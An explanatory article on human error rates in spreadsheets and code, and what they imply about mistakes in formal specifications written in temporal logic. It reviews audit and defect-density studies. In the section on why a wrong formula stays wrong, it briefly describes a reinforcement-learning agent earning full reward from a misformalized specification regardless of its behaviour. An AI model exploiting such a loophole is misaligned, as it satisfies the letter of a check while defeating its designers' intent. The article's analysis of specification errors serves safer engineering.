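# Human error rates in spreadsheets and code, and what they predict for formal specifications

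## What is a human error base rate, and what is a formal specification?

Human error research is the study of how often, and in what ways, people fail at tasks they know how to do. Researchers have pursued it for more than a century, in fields as different as typing, algebra, car accidents and nuclear power. A formal specification is a statement of what a system must or must not do, written in a language with exact rules of meaning. Engineers write formal specifications for hardware, communication protocols, aircraft software and robots, and have begun to write them for AI systems. If people make mistakes in specifications as often as in other careful work, that limits how far anyone can trust a system that meets its specification.

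### Errors per hundred actions

The basic measure in this research is the base error rate, which is the long-run number of errors per 100 opportunities on a given kind of task. A clerk who copies 10,000 figures and gets 50 wrong has a base error rate of 0.5 for that task. To use the measure, one has to choose an element, the unit for counting errors, such as a spreadsheet cell, a line of code or a clause (one separately stated requirement in a specification). The artifact is the whole spreadsheet, program or specification.

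Error rates are much higher for whole artifacts than for their individual elements. Raymond Panko, a business-school researcher at the University of Hawaii, has collected error studies from many fields, and his *Thinking is Bad* (2008) sorts them by level. People get mechanical actions, such as typing a word or pointing at a cell, right 99.5 to 99.8 percent of the time. They get a sentence, a line of code or a spreadsheet formula, each of which takes some thought, right 95 to 98 percent of the time. For a whole document, program module or spreadsheet module, Panko puts accuracy at zero. That zero is partly for effect, since a good share of the small spreadsheets that people build in experiments are correct. But he is right that accuracy drops at this level, because an artifact is correct only if every element in it is.

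*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that researchers in different fields found during the 1980s that their error rates were nearly identical for tasks of similar mental difficulty. In simple but nontrivial work, such as writing, calculating and coding, people usually make 1 to 5 errors per 100 actions, and the error rate for spreadsheet cells is in the same range. Easier tasks have lower rates. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) gives about 0.5 errors per 100 switches flipped, compared with 2 to 5 per 100 lines of code.

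In *The Cognitive Science of Spreadsheet Errors*, Panko (2013) attributes errors to the way human thinking trades some accuracy for speed, whatever the subject matter. He says the mind has evolved to "gamble" in a way that fails only a few percent of the time. He borrows an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in which a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Asked the price of the ball, about half of people immediately and confidently answer ten cents. The correct answer is five cents. They have solved an easier problem without noticing. If errors do come from a general mechanism like this one, a new kind of written work should have the usual error rate unless something about it is special.

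Panko's claim that tasks of comparable mental difficulty have similar error rates deserves moderate confidence. He cites no study for the 1980s convergence, and many of his figures come from a compilation that he maintains. The range is also wide, and an author who makes one error in 100 clauses is in a very different position from one who makes five. A more basic problem is that he gives no independent measure of "comparable mental difficulty," so if two tasks have different error rates, a defender can always reply that one must have been harder. The claim can be tested only if someone judges two tasks to be alike in difficulty before counting the errors.

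### Formal specifications and temporal logic

*Formal Specification*, van Lamsweerde's 2000 survey of the field, defines a formal specification as the expression, in some formal language, of a collection of properties that a system should satisfy. A language is formal if it has rules for which sentences are well formed, what they mean, and what can be inferred from them. A carefully drafted legal clause may be precise, but it is not formal, because no software can mechanically work out its consequences.

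Much of the work on specifications for moving systems uses temporal logic, a logic for statements about sequences of states. The most common version is linear temporal logic, or LTL. It treats one run of a system as an endless sequence of states, known as a trace, and each formula is either true or false of a given trace. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, a study of how people misread and miswrite LTL, give the standard definitions. Number the states of a trace from 0. A formula with no temporal operator in it concerns state 0 only. Four operators reach further:

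| Operator | True of a trace if |
|---|---|
| always P | P holds from every state onward: from state 0, from state 1, and so on |
| eventually P | P holds from at least one state onward, possibly state 0 |
| next P | P holds from state 1 onward |
| P until Q | Q holds from some state k onward, and P holds from every state before k |

Take the requirement "every request is eventually granted". It is an instance of a very common form. *Response Property Pattern*, an entry in an online catalogue of specification patterns, gives the granting of a requested resource as perhaps the most common example of a cause that an effect must follow. In LTL the requirement becomes:

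`always (request → eventually grant)`

The arrow means "if … then". The formula requires that from every state onward, if there is a request in that state, there is a grant in that state or a later one. Now drop the first word:

`request → eventually grant`

This is still a perfectly good formula, and read aloud it sounds much the same: "if there is a request, there is eventually a grant". But the arrow now stands outside any temporal operator, so the condition concerns state 0 alone. The formula covers a request made at the very first moment and no other request. The two versions part company on quite ordinary runs:

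| Run of the system | With "always" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request at state 0, grant at state 2, then nothing | true | true |
| Request at state 0, never a grant | false | false |
| Nothing at state 0, request at state 1, never a grant | false | true |
| Request at state 0, grant at state 2, request at state 5, no further grant | false | true |
| No request at any time | true | true |

A system that starts idle and then ignores every request satisfies the shorter formula. The shorter formula is a misformalization, a well-formed formal statement that does not mean what its author intended. Its mistake, a missing "always", was the most common error when Greenman and colleagues asked people to translate English sentences into LTL, and in every round of the study, every question had at least one answer with this mistake. The last row of the table shows a different hazard, where both formulas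 are true only because their condition never arises. Logicians call a statement that is true for this reason vacuous.

Other small changes to the formula have effects just as large. If "next" replaces "eventually", the grant must arrive exactly one step after the request, and if the operator is removed, it must arrive in the same step. The plausible-looking formula `request until grant` requires the request to hold at every step until the grant arrives, and it requires a grant on every run, even if there was no request.

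Specialists also make mistakes with "until". Greenman and colleagues report that people often wrote `(always Red) until (not Red)` for a signal light. The researchers describe this formula as unsatisfiable, but it is satisfiable under their own definition. The k in the definition may be 0, in which case nothing has to hold beforehand, so any trace that begins with the red light off makes the formula true.

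Even the correct formula leaves open some details that a client might care about. One grant can answer several requests, as *Response Property Pattern* points out, and the system may issue grants that nobody requested. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a grant satisfies the formula however late it comes. The formula also doesn't define what counts as a request in the actual machine. Van Lamsweerde stresses that someone has to explain in ordinary language what each term refers to in the world, and that specifiers often neglect this step.

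### Why a wrong formula stays wrong

A human colleague told "if there is a request, grant it" will assume that this applies all day, but the tools that read formal specifications do not add such assumptions. Greenman and colleagues write that in verification, planning and the automatic construction of systems from formulas, "the tool will blindly apply this property". A model checker is a program that examines every possible run of a model of a system and either confirms that a formula holds on all of them or returns a run on which it fails. A planner searches for a course of action that makes the formula true.

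Suppose an engineer wants a robot to stay off a staircase but writes `not on_stairs` instead of `always (not on_stairs)`. Any plan that starts with the robot off the stairs meets the requirement, even if it sends the robot down them a second later. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by scoring its behaviour with a numerical reward. If a formula supplies the reward, the agent learns whatever makes the formula true. An agent rewarded for satisfying the shorter request formula gets the full reward on every run that starts without a request, whatever it does afterwards.

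Working with the tools sometimes exposes such mistakes. A formula that is too strict tends to fail on runs that the engineer considers fine, which prompts the engineer to look for the reason. A formula that is too loose is more dangerous because the check usually succeeds. Greenman and colleagues also note that the system and the formula can be wrong in the same way, so that no counterexample appears. Their project began when two of them attended a research talk on LTL in robot planning. The speaker's short introduction to the logic contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor an audience with some knowledge of LTL spotted it.

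Rozier (2016), in *Specification*, applies "garbage in, garbage out" to the whole field of formal methods, which depends heavily on the specifications it uses. This dependence is likely to grow. The organisers of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, expect automatic code generation from high-level specifications to become a dominant way of producing software, and people who no longer read the code can only make sure that the specification is right.

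### From cells and lines to clauses

People err on a few percent of spreadsheet cells and a few percent of lines of code. Writing a clause of a formal specification seems about as difficult, since it also means writing a short expression in an exact notation while keeping the rest of the artifact in mind. This suggests that people will err on a few percent of clauses, and that a specification with many clauses will usually contain at least one error. Van Lamsweerde similarly judges that writing a correct specification is "probably as difficult as writing a correct program" and adds that formal specifications are rarely correct at first, but this is experienced opinion without a count of errors.

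The prediction could fail in two places: the choice of element, and the assumption that the tasks are alike.

An error rate means little unless the reader knows its denominator. If a spreadsheet has 300 filled cells, 100 of which hold formulas, and three of the formulas are wrong, its error rate is 1 percent of cells or 3 percent of formulas. The rate also depends on when errors are counted. Two early experiments in Panko's tables counted only formula cells, before the subjects had a chance to correct their mistakes, and gave rates of 9 and 21 percent, far above the usual range.

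Clauses make the problem worse because they vary widely in size. The request formula has two temporal operators and two basic facts. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett's *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* gives an elevator requirement that is also a single sentence in English: between a call at a floor and the opening of the doors there, the elevator may arrive at that floor at most twice. The LTL version contains an "always", an "eventually" and five nested "untils", with sixteen mentions of three basic facts. It could count as one opportunity for error, seven, or more than twenty, depending on whether we count the whole clause, its temporal operators, or the operators plus every mention of a fact. At 3 errors per 100 elements, the first count gives a 3 percent chance that the clause is wrong, and the second gives about 19 percent. The spreadsheet research doesn't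 settle which count to use.

The error rate for clauses might be low because most clauses are repetitive. Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources and found that 92 percent were instances of a small set of patterns, such as "this never happens" or "this always follows that". An author who can copy a template has fewer decisions to make, but can still pick the wrong template. For example, "every request leads to a grant" and "every grant follows a request" are both standard patterns, but they are different requirements.

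Other differences suggest a higher error rate for formal specifications. Panko remarks that most lines of code are very simple, and that compilers catch most misplaced parentheses and similar slips. But a formula in a specification passes any syntax check even if it is missing an "always". A spreadsheet cell shows its author a number as soon as it is complete, and a program can be run, whereas a specification formula shows nothing until someone tests it against a trace or a model. The notation can also be further from how the author thinks. Van Lamsweerde reports that many novices get even the deletion of an element from a set wrong in one style of specification, which defines operations by equations between them.

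A base error rate also suits slips better than misconceptions. Slips occur more or less at random across a long series of similar actions. Greenman and colleagues distinguish mistakes in general, which can have any cause, from misconceptions, which are wrong ideas about what an operator means. Some of their subjects used the operator "after" to join two clauses, as English does, although it takes only one in the language they were writing. An author with that belief will repeat the error wherever the operator comes up, and rereading the formula will not help. The average across many authors might still be a few errors per 100 clauses, but it could be a poor estimate for any single specification, since one author may make no such error and another may make the same one a dozen times.

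## How often do spreadsheets contain errors?

Researchers have counted spreadsheet errors in experiments, where people build a spreadsheet from a written problem, and in field audits, where auditors inspect spreadsheets that organisations already use. An experimenter has the correct solution and can find every error, but the spreadsheets are small and nobody depends on them. Auditors have no correct solution to check against, so they miss some errors and disagree about others.

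### Laboratory experiments

Panko averaged 14 experiments in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone, and got a cell error rate of 3.9 percent. The cell error rate is the share of cells in which an error originates, so a cell that is wrong only because it uses a wrong number from elsewhere does not count.

In a typical experiment, described in Panko's *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2003), 35 students who had taken a spreadsheet course each built a two-year income forecast for a company that sells microwave slow cookers to restaurants. A paragraph of text gave them the price, unit costs, salaries, rent, tax rate and expected sales. Eighty-six percent made at least one error. Another 45 students did the same task in groups of three, and only four of the 15 groups made any errors. In an earlier list of experiments, Panko gives cell error rates of 4.6 percent for the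 students working alone and 1.0 percent for the groups.

The 3.9 percent depends a good deal on the choice of tasks. The slow-cooker problem is an easier version of one on which students working alone made errors in 5.6 percent of cells. Panko reworded the earlier problem and removed a calculation about a capital purchase that most students could not do. On another of his tasks, about building walls, undergraduates made errors in only about 2 percent of cells. In *Improving Methodology in Spreadsheet Error Research*, Panko concedes that experimenters have used only a few tasks and calls the wall task especially problematic because it is so easy. A different mix of the same tasks could have moved the average up or down by a percentage point.

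The experiments also differ in which cells they count. Some studies on Panko's list count only formula cells, and two count only cells that link worksheets. In those two, error rates ranged from 7 to 17 percent.

It is hard to say how well these results carry over to spreadsheets in use. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, warn against a direct comparison because real spreadsheets are typically large, built by teams over long periods, and used repeatedly. Most of the experimental spreadsheets had 25 to 50 cells, whereas 9,120 spreadsheets from the energy company Enron contained 20.3 million formula cells, an average of more than 2,000 each.

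In one experiment in the review, 70 people went back to spreadsheets they had built and changed some of the parameters. Only 13 of them corrected any errors, and the total number of errors went up. This casts doubt on the idea that the laboratory rate overstates the rate in the field because people notice their mistakes when they reuse a spreadsheet.

### Audits of spreadsheets in use

The best-known figure is that 94 percent of spreadsheets contain errors. Panko calculated it by pooling 85 spreadsheets from six audits, which he says took several days per spreadsheet. The table below lists the audits. The thresholds in its last column come mostly from his other papers, including Panko and Ordway's *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), which deals with spreadsheets used to prepare companies' financial reports.

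| Audit | Spreadsheets | With errors | Who inspected, and how | What counted as an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hicks, 1995 | 1 | 100% | Team of three, using a method from software inspection | No threshold given |
| Coopers & Lybrand, 1997 | 23 | 91% | Commercial audit | Results off by at least 5% |
| KPMG, 1998 | 22 | 91% | Commercial audit | Errors that could affect decisions |
| Lukasik, 1998 | 2 | 100% | Rebuilt the model in another language | No threshold given |
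| Butler, 2000 | 7 | 86% | UK tax authority, concentrating on high-risk formulas | Errors that meant more tax was due |
| Lawrence and Lee, 2004 | 30 | 100% | Commercial audit | An "issue" that the auditor raised with the developer |

The percentages work out to 80 of 85 spreadsheets containing errors. This looks like an undercount, because Coopers & Lybrand passed any spreadsheet whose results were off by less than 5 percent, and the tax authority had no reason to count mistakes that made a business overpay.

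Lawrence and Lee's 30 spreadsheets, by contrast, inflate the error rate. Powell and colleagues point out that the auditors raised their issues on the initial version of each model, which developers then revised six times on average before completing it. The issues were therefore not necessarily errors, and they were found in first versions rather than in spreadsheets in use. Excluding those 30 hardly changes the overall rate, since 50 of the other 55 spreadsheets, or 91 percent, had errors. But 45 of those 55 come from two accountancy firms, and KPMG's figure comes from a press release. None of the samples was random, and companies are more likely to pay for an audit when a model is large, important or already under suspicion.

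The same 30 spreadsheets make a much bigger difference to the cell error rate. An earlier version of Panko's pool had 88 spreadsheets, including three more from an industrial firm. Cell error rates were available for 43 of the 88, and Panko gave their average as 5.2 percent. This average weights each spreadsheet equally, so it mostly reflects Lawrence and Lee's 30, at 6.9 percent. The other 13 average about 1.3 percent. Powell and colleagues conclude that the published evidence is too weak for any reliable estimate, but add that no study of actual spreadsheets has found errors to be rare.

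Older audits found errors in a far smaller share of spreadsheets. In 2000, Panko reported errors in 24 percent of 367 spreadsheets and attributed the low figure to weak methods in the early audits. But the 367 include 55 of the spreadsheets in the table above, nearly all of which had errors. The rows he printed add up to only 347, and the missing 20 are probably from an audit by Cragg and King, which fits the total exactly. If so, the early audits alone cover 312 spreadsheets and found errors in 38 of them, or 12 percent.

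These early audits are varied. Cragg and King's single auditor spent about two hours on each of the 20 spreadsheets and found errors in five. Davies and Ikin found "major errors" in four of 19, and Panko used that figure. But only five of the 19 had no faults at all, so counting every fault would have given an error rate of 74 percent instead of 21. The remaining 273 were British tax cases from small businesses, and about 11 percent of them had errors that required a further payment.

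Weak methods may not explain much of the gap. According to Powell and colleagues, the tax authority used the same procedure for those 273 cases as for the seven spreadsheets in Butler's later audit, 86 percent of which had errors. The authority had software to help with the later audit, but a more natural explanation is that the seven were a different kind of spreadsheet. Chance could also have played a part, since there were only seven.

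### The 2024 headline

In August 2024 the science news site Phys.org ran the headline *Study finds 94% of business spreadsheets have critical errors* (2024) and credited the finding to a recent study led by Pak-Lok Poon. That study, *Spreadsheet quality assurance* by Poon, Lau and colleagues (2023), is a literature review of 122 papers drawn from decades of journals and conference proceedings, and it did not audit any spreadsheets. It mentions the 94 percent figure once in its introduction, as background, and uses the word "faults", not critical errors.

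Poon and colleagues cite two articles for this figure, and judging by their titles, neither is an audit. McDaid and Rust's 2009 article is about test-driven development, which means writing tests for a spreadsheet while building it, and Panko's 2007 article is about two experiments in reducing overconfidence. Panko's article appears to be a later version of his 2003 paper with the slow-cooker experiment. That earlier paper gave the audit figure as 91 percent of 54 spreadsheets. Adding Hicks's one spreadsheet, the three from the industrial firm and Lawrence and Lee's 30 brings the total to 88, with errors in 94 percent. The headline figure almost certainly comes from this pool. If so, the "recent" finding rests on 88 spreadsheets, in audits that appeared between 1995 and 2004.

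In January 2024, Tech Newsday's *90% of spreadsheets have at least one major error* attributed its figure to a recent study of spreadsheets with more than 150 rows. But that description fits a 1997 Coopers & Lybrand audit, which covered 23 spreadsheets of more than 150 rows.

The word "critical" has little support. In 2003 Panko interviewed professional auditors at two British companies, each of whom checked about three dozen spreadsheets a year. Panko and Ordway report that both said they had never seen a major spreadsheet without errors, but that only about 5 percent had very serious ones. A result that is off by 5 percent, the Coopers & Lybrand threshold, can matter to a business, but it is much milder than the errors those auditors considered very serious.

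### The Dartmouth audits

The best-documented field evidence comes from two series of audits that Stephen Powell, Kenneth Baker and Barry Lawson carried out at Dartmouth College. The audits were part of the Tuck School of Business' *Spreadsheet Engineering Research Project*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology funded. The three researchers wrote out their auditing procedure in detail and trained a group of researchers to apply it, so that others could repeat the work.

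An audit of 50 spreadsheets from a variety of organisations, containing 270,722 formulas, found errors in 0.87 to 1.79 percent of formula cells, depending on the definition of an error. Bradley and McDaid (2009) explain in *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* that the higher figure includes poor practice, such as a number typed directly into a formula that happens to give the right result. The lower figure counts only formula cells that gave a wrong result. Both figures are probably too low, because the auditors could not consult the developers and sometimes accepted a suspicious formula when they could not be sure it was wrong.

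The follow-up, *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2007), removed this uncertainty. Powell, Lawson and Baker recruited five volunteers from each of five organisations, and each volunteer supplied one spreadsheet. Two researchers audited each spreadsheet independently. They used software to map the sheets and flag unusual cells, then read every original formula and most of the copies. They discussed each suspicious item, or "issue", with the developer and classed it as an error, a poor practice or no error. They then corrected each error and recorded how much the value of the most important affected cell changed.

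| Organisation | Issues | Errors | Errors that changed a number | Spreadsheets with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two large firms, in finance and manufacturing | 201 | 40 | 25 | 8 of 10 |
| Consulting company | 60 | 7 | 4 | 5 of 5 |
| College | 115 | 70 | 41 | 3 of 5 |
| Small consulting company | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| All | 381 | 117 | 70 | 16 of 25 |

Sixteen of the 25 spreadsheets, or 64 percent, had at least one error, well below Panko's 94 percent. Only 11, or 44 percent, had an error that changed a number. The errors were very unevenly spread. Two spreadsheets from the college accounted for 66 of the 117 errors, while two others from the same college had none. The small consulting company, whose spreadsheets the researchers call "works of art", also had none. Because authors differ this much, an average error rate is a poor guide to any one author.

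Forty-seven errors had no numerical effect. Often a formula referred to the wrong cell, but that cell held the same value as the right one. Such a formula will give a wrong answer as soon as either value changes. A formal specification can contain the same kind of hidden error if a wrong formula gives the right verdict on every run anyone has tried. About seven in ten of the errors that did have an effect changed the result by less than 10 percent. But four changed it by more than 100 percent, and the largest error in money terms came to about $110 million.

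These 25 spreadsheets may well have been better than average, because the developers were volunteers and the researchers had asked for recent spreadsheets that the developers understood well. The developers also helped decide what counted as an error, and a few already knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" but thought the answer close enough. Still, their explanations cleared up many false alarms, and fewer than a third of the issues turned out to be errors. If the same proportion held for Lawrence and Lee's audits, their 6.9 percent would fall to about 2 percent, close to the Dartmouth figures. The comparison is rough, since the two groups of auditors may have had very different ideas of what was worth raising.

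### Why the rates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how people count. Suppose a budget has 200 cells of input data and ten formulas, and its author writes each formula once for January and copies it across the other 11 months. That makes 120 formula cells and 320 filled cells in all. One of the ten original formulas is wrong, so its 11 copies are wrong too.

| What is counted | Calculation | Error rate |
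|---|---|---|
| Separate errors per filled cell | 1 of 320 | 0.3% |
| Separate errors per formula cell | 1 of 120 | 0.8% |
| Wrong cells per filled cell | 12 of 320 | 3.8% |
| Wrong cells per formula cell | 12 of 120 | 10% |
| Wrong originals per original formula | 1 of 10 | 10% |

A single mistake can thus give a rate of 0.3 percent or 10 percent, and published studies have used several of these methods. Lawrence and Lee counted original formulas. Clermont and colleagues, who audited three workbooks at the industrial firm, counted all non-empty cells. For this reason, Bradley and McDaid object to the pooled average of 5.2 percent, and they note that one of its rates covers only high-risk formulas.

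The error rate depends just as much on what counts as an error. Clermont and colleagues marked 1,832 of 60,446 cells (3.0 percent) as errors, but only 241 (0.4 percent of all cells) were quantitative errors, meaning that they made a number wrong in the current version of the spreadsheet.

Copying has a large effect on the Dartmouth figures too. In the audit of 50 spreadsheets, each separate error affected about ten cells on average, so the 1.79 percent of formula cells affected came from roughly 480 separate errors, or one for every 560 formula cells. That rate, about 0.2 percent, is far below any found in the laboratory, but it makes the spreadsheets' authors look more accurate than they were because every copied formula counts as an opportunity for error. A large share of the formula cells must have been copies, and copying a formula along a row is much easier than writing one.

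Writing a clause of a specification is more like writing an original formula than copying one, so the most useful rate for specifications is errors per original formula. Panko and Ordway put this rate at about 2 percent, even after careful development. They present the figure as a summary of the research, but few of the audits behind it counted original formulas, so it could easily be off by a factor of two.

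All the field rates leave out errors that the auditors missed. Panko complains that researchers rarely test their inspection methods, often rely on a single inspector, and start work without a proper explanation of the spreadsheet. He recommends having several people inspect the same spreadsheet independently, because the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many errors they all missed. Suppose two inspectors find 60 errors each, 45 of them the same. Each has found three quarters of the other's errors, which suggests that each has found about three quarters of all the errors, and that there are about 80 in total. Together they have found 75, so about five remain. The true number is likely to be higher, since an error that is hard for one inspector to see is usually hard for the other. The Dartmouth researchers had two auditors for each of their 25 spreadsheets, but Powell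 and colleagues report only the combined findings.

A cruder correction uses Panko's report that, in nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people found on average 60 percent of the errors in a spreadsheet. If the Dartmouth auditors found the same share in their 50 spreadsheets, about 1.5 percent of formula cells would actually have errors that give wrong results, or about 3 percent with poor practice included. The auditors were trained and used software, so they probably found more, which would make the correction smaller. But Powell and colleagues say that an audit of the spreadsheet alone cannot reveal whether its author misunderstood the problem, and that they had no practical way to check most of the input data. The Dartmouth rates don't include errors of those kinds.

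## How many defects does professional code contain before and after testing?

Software companies often record defects as they find them, so there is much more evidence on code than on spreadsheets, and it covers more of the product's life. Programmers introduce defects as they write code, and they and their colleagues find some of these before release by compiling, inspecting and testing it. A defect that remains after testing and release is a residual defect. Engineers usually express defect counts at any stage as a defect density, meaning known defects per thousand lines of code, so 2 defects per 100 lines is a density of 20. A density means little without the stage at which it was measured, because the same program can go from 100 to 5 between the first draft and delivery to the customer.

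### Defects made and defects found

In a code inspection, a small team reads a colleague's program in search of defects. (Companies use teams because a single reader misses more than half of them.) Panko supports his claim that programmers err on a few percent of lines with four large industrial collections:

| Published by | Code examined | Defects per 100 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Weller, 1993 | More than 6,000 inspections | 1.9 |
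| O'Neill, 1994 | National Software Quality Experiment | 2.0 |
| Cohen, 2006 | 2,500 inspections at Cisco Systems | 3.2 |
| Graden and Horsley, 1986 | 2.5 million lines at AT&T, over eight releases | 3.7 |

These rates are close together, even though the data come from different companies over twenty years. Panko treats them as rates of errors made, but they are rates of defects found. As in the spreadsheet audits, the inspectors missed some errors and the programmers had already fixed others, so the rate of errors made must be higher.

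Inspectors also record many defects that cannot make a program go wrong. In O'Neill's published breakdown, about 41 percent of the defects were gaps in documentation and 23 percent were departures from standards. Mistakes in logic, function, syntax and data together made up about 23 percent. If the same mix held for the 1994 figure, about 0.5 of the 2.0 defects per 100 lines could have affected what the program did.

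The best-known count of the defects developers introduce is much higher. Watts Humphrey of the Software Engineering Institute analysed more than 8,000 programs by 810 industrial developers (SEI, 2009). On average they made 120.8 defects per thousand lines, or about one every eight lines. The best quarter of developers averaged 61.9, the best tenth 28.9 and the best hundredth 11.2.

These figures come from a training course, not from commercial products. Rod Chapman (2021), who has taught the course, explained on a mailing list that each developer wrote about ten small programs alone, so the figures include no effects of scale or teamwork. In the same discussion, the software researcher Derek Jones told Martyn Thomas (2021) that Humphrey's table should have been labelled "detected" defects, since nobody knows how many the developers overlooked or how hard they looked.

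Humphrey's 120.8 defects per thousand lines and the inspection figures could well describe the same process at different points. According to an article in Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, developers typically find about half of their defects while compiling, which would leave about 60 per thousand lines in Humphrey's programs. If inspectors mostly see code that already compiles, the 19 to 37 they report would be between a third and three fifths of the remaining defects, which is a believable share for a team to find. The match is loose, because course exercises and commercial code may have quite different error rates.

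For specifications, the stage at which defects are counted matters more than the exact number. A temporal-logic formula that the tool accepts has passed the equivalent of compiling, and often nothing else. The closest figure from programming is therefore around 6 defects per 100 lines, for code that compiles but that nobody has checked, rather than the 2 to 4 that inspectors later find. Some evidence also suggests that documents written before the code have a higher density of defects than the code. *An analysis of defect densities found during software inspections* covers 203 inspections over three years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Inspectors found significantly more defects in requirements than in later work, and the density fell exponentially as the work came closer to code. Those requirements were ordinary documents, though, and a page of requirements covers far more of a system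 than a page of code does.

### What successive checks leave behind

Each check removes a share of the defects that reach it. For example, a program of 10,000 lines with 20 defects per thousand lines has 200 defects. Humphrey says industrial software enters testing at roughly this density. A team might inspect the program, then test each component separately (unit testing), then test the whole (system testing).

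Published estimates suggest what share of defects each stage finds. IfSQ's *Inspection catches 70% of defects* cites a 1996 article by the software consultant Capers Jones, who estimated that design and code inspections together find 70 percent or more. According to the Dr. Dobb's article, unit testing finds half of the defects that reach it. Humphrey writes that testing of large systems typically finds less than half, so 50 percent is slightly high for system testing. Seventy percent is also slightly high for code inspection alone, because Jones's figure includes design inspections.

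Fixes also introduce new defects. In a conference talk, Bull HN Information Systems (1999), a computer company, reported that 10 percent of fixes added a defect on a project where it inspected every fix. It had planned for 20 percent and had heard folklore of up to 50 percent.

| After this stage | Share found | Defects left if every fix is clean | If 10% of fixes add a defect | If 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
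| Start | – | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Inspection | 70% | 60 | 74 | 130 |
| Unit testing | 50% | 30 | 41 | 98 |
| System testing | 50% | 15 | 22 | 73 |

Each entry is the number of defects before the stage multiplied by 1 − *e*(1 − *b*), where *e* is the share of defects found and *b* is the share of fixes that add a defect. If no fix adds a defect, inspection multiplies the total by 0.3 and each round of testing halves it, which leaves 15 defects, or 1.5 per thousand lines. If *b* is Bull's measured 10 percent, the program ships with 2.2 defects per thousand lines, and with the folklore figure it ships with 7.3. If the team skips the inspection and *b* is 10 percent, about 6 per thousand lines remain.

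The calculation assumes that every stage finds the same share of the defects that reach it. This is too optimistic for the later stages, because defects that survive one test tend to be hard to reach by testing. Humphrey describes a "testing footprint", the set of conditions under which anyone has run the program. Good testing removes nearly all defects that show up inside the footprint but none that show up only outside it. If 20 of the 200 defects lie outside, repeated testing can't bring the density below 2 per thousand lines. Inspection can still find them, since a reader doesn't have to trigger a defect to see it.

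The time needed to find defects also limits how many are removed. Dr. Dobb's reports that unit testing finds two or three defects an hour, while system testing takes 10 to 20 hours per defect. A defect missed in unit testing therefore takes 20 to 60 times as long to find in system testing.

### Measurements of released code

Shah, Morisio and Torchiano (2012), in *An Overview of Software Defect Density*, gathered published figures for 109 released software projects from 19 papers. They discarded one project with 120 defects per thousand lines. The rest ranged from 0.05 to nearly 50, with a mean of 7.47 and a median of 4.3. The mean is higher than the median because a minority of projects had very high defect densities.

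These densities are cumulative. The researchers divided the number of defects reported since the first release by the size of the code at the end of the period. Developers have since fixed many of those defects, so the figure is closer to the number that users received than to the number still present. The data are also less direct than two decimal places suggest. According to *Empirical Characterization of Software Quality* (Shah, 2014), a thesis that includes the full study, Shah and his co-workers took the densities for 46 percent of the projects straight from the papers, calculated another 45 percent from defect counts and code sizes, and extrapolated the remaining 9 percent from averages.

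Larger projects had much lower densities:

| Size of project | Projects | Mean density | Median density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 400,000 lines | 88 | 8.63 | 5.3 |
| 400,000 to 2 million lines | 15 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| More than 2 million lines | 5 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Shah suggests that large projects put serious effort into testing while small ones often neglect it. That may be right, but the bottom row has only five projects, and users of a very large program may also use a smaller part of it. Open-source projects had a lower mean than closed-source ones (4.66 against 8.6), and Java projects had a lower mean than C projects (5.9 against 10.0). These two effects are hard to separate because 39 of the 43 C projects were closed source and more than half of the Java projects were open source.

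A 2003 survey of 104 projects, described in eWeek, found much lower defect rates than the scoping study. The medians per 100,000 lines were 2 defects in Japan, 23 in Europe and other countries, 26 in India and 40 in the United States. The American figure is equivalent to 0.4 per thousand lines, a tenth of the scoping study's median. The survey counted defects that customers reported in the first 12 months, whereas many projects in the scoping study had been collecting reports for years.

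A third approach measures programs in function points, a unit based on what a program does for its users, instead of lines of code. *Software Defect Density Analysis* (López-Martín, 2019) used an international database of projects measured this way. In the first month of use, the median was 12.5 defects per 1,000 function points for new software and 22 for enhancements to existing software. Converting these figures to defects per line requires an assumption about how many lines a function point takes. Of the 8,261 projects in the database, only 1,035 had any record of defects in the delivered software, and companies that keep such records are probably more careful than those that don't.

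### Where the usual figures come from

The most commonly quoted figure for ordinary software is 1 to 25 defects per thousand delivered lines. Shah traces it to Steve McConnell's programming handbook *Code Complete*, which gives it as an industry average and cites earlier books and papers in support. The figure is a summary of experience, not a measurement. It holds up reasonably well, since 89 of the 109 projects in the scoping study fall within it, but the range is so wide that this is weak confirmation.

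Horner and Symons (2019) write that four decades of studies agree on about one to two observable errors per hundred lines, whatever the application. That is 10 to 20 per thousand, which is well above the scoping study's mean for released code but the same as Humphrey's estimate for large programs entering system testing. The agreement is therefore probably due in part to people quoting error densities without saying at what stage they were measured.

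Humphrey reports that organisations at the lowest of five levels of process maturity delivered software with 7.5 defects per thousand lines, and those at the highest delivered software with 1.05. The numbers come from Capers Jones, and Humphrey's colleague Noopur Davis converted them into defects per line. Jones's data are hard to check. DevelopSense, a software-testing consultancy, reviewed a 2002 presentation of his US averages and found no explanation of where its "defect potentials" came from, so these figures are best treated as an experienced consultant's estimates.

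Cleanroom is a method in which programmers reason rigorously about their code before anyone runs it. The figure usually cited for it is 0.1 defects per thousand lines after release, which McConnell took from a 1990 paper by Richard Cobb and Harlan Mills. The rate was measured, but Mills invented the method, and McConnell presents the rate as the lowest achieved, not a typical one.

In a 1996 magazine article, Charles Fishman reported one error in each of the last three versions of the Space Shuttle's flight software, each 420,000 lines long, and 17 errors in the last eleven versions together. This comes to between 0.002 and 0.004 errors per thousand lines, which is very low. The software has a reputation for having had no defects in 500,000 lines, but McConnell's source for that claim is Fishman's article, which does not quite support it.

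### A density counts only what someone found

The basic objection to all of these figures is that they count only the defects someone has found. Derek Jones says he can write programs with no defects per thousand lines "simply by putting zero effort into detecting defects". After release, a popular program has a higher recorded density than an equally good one with no users.

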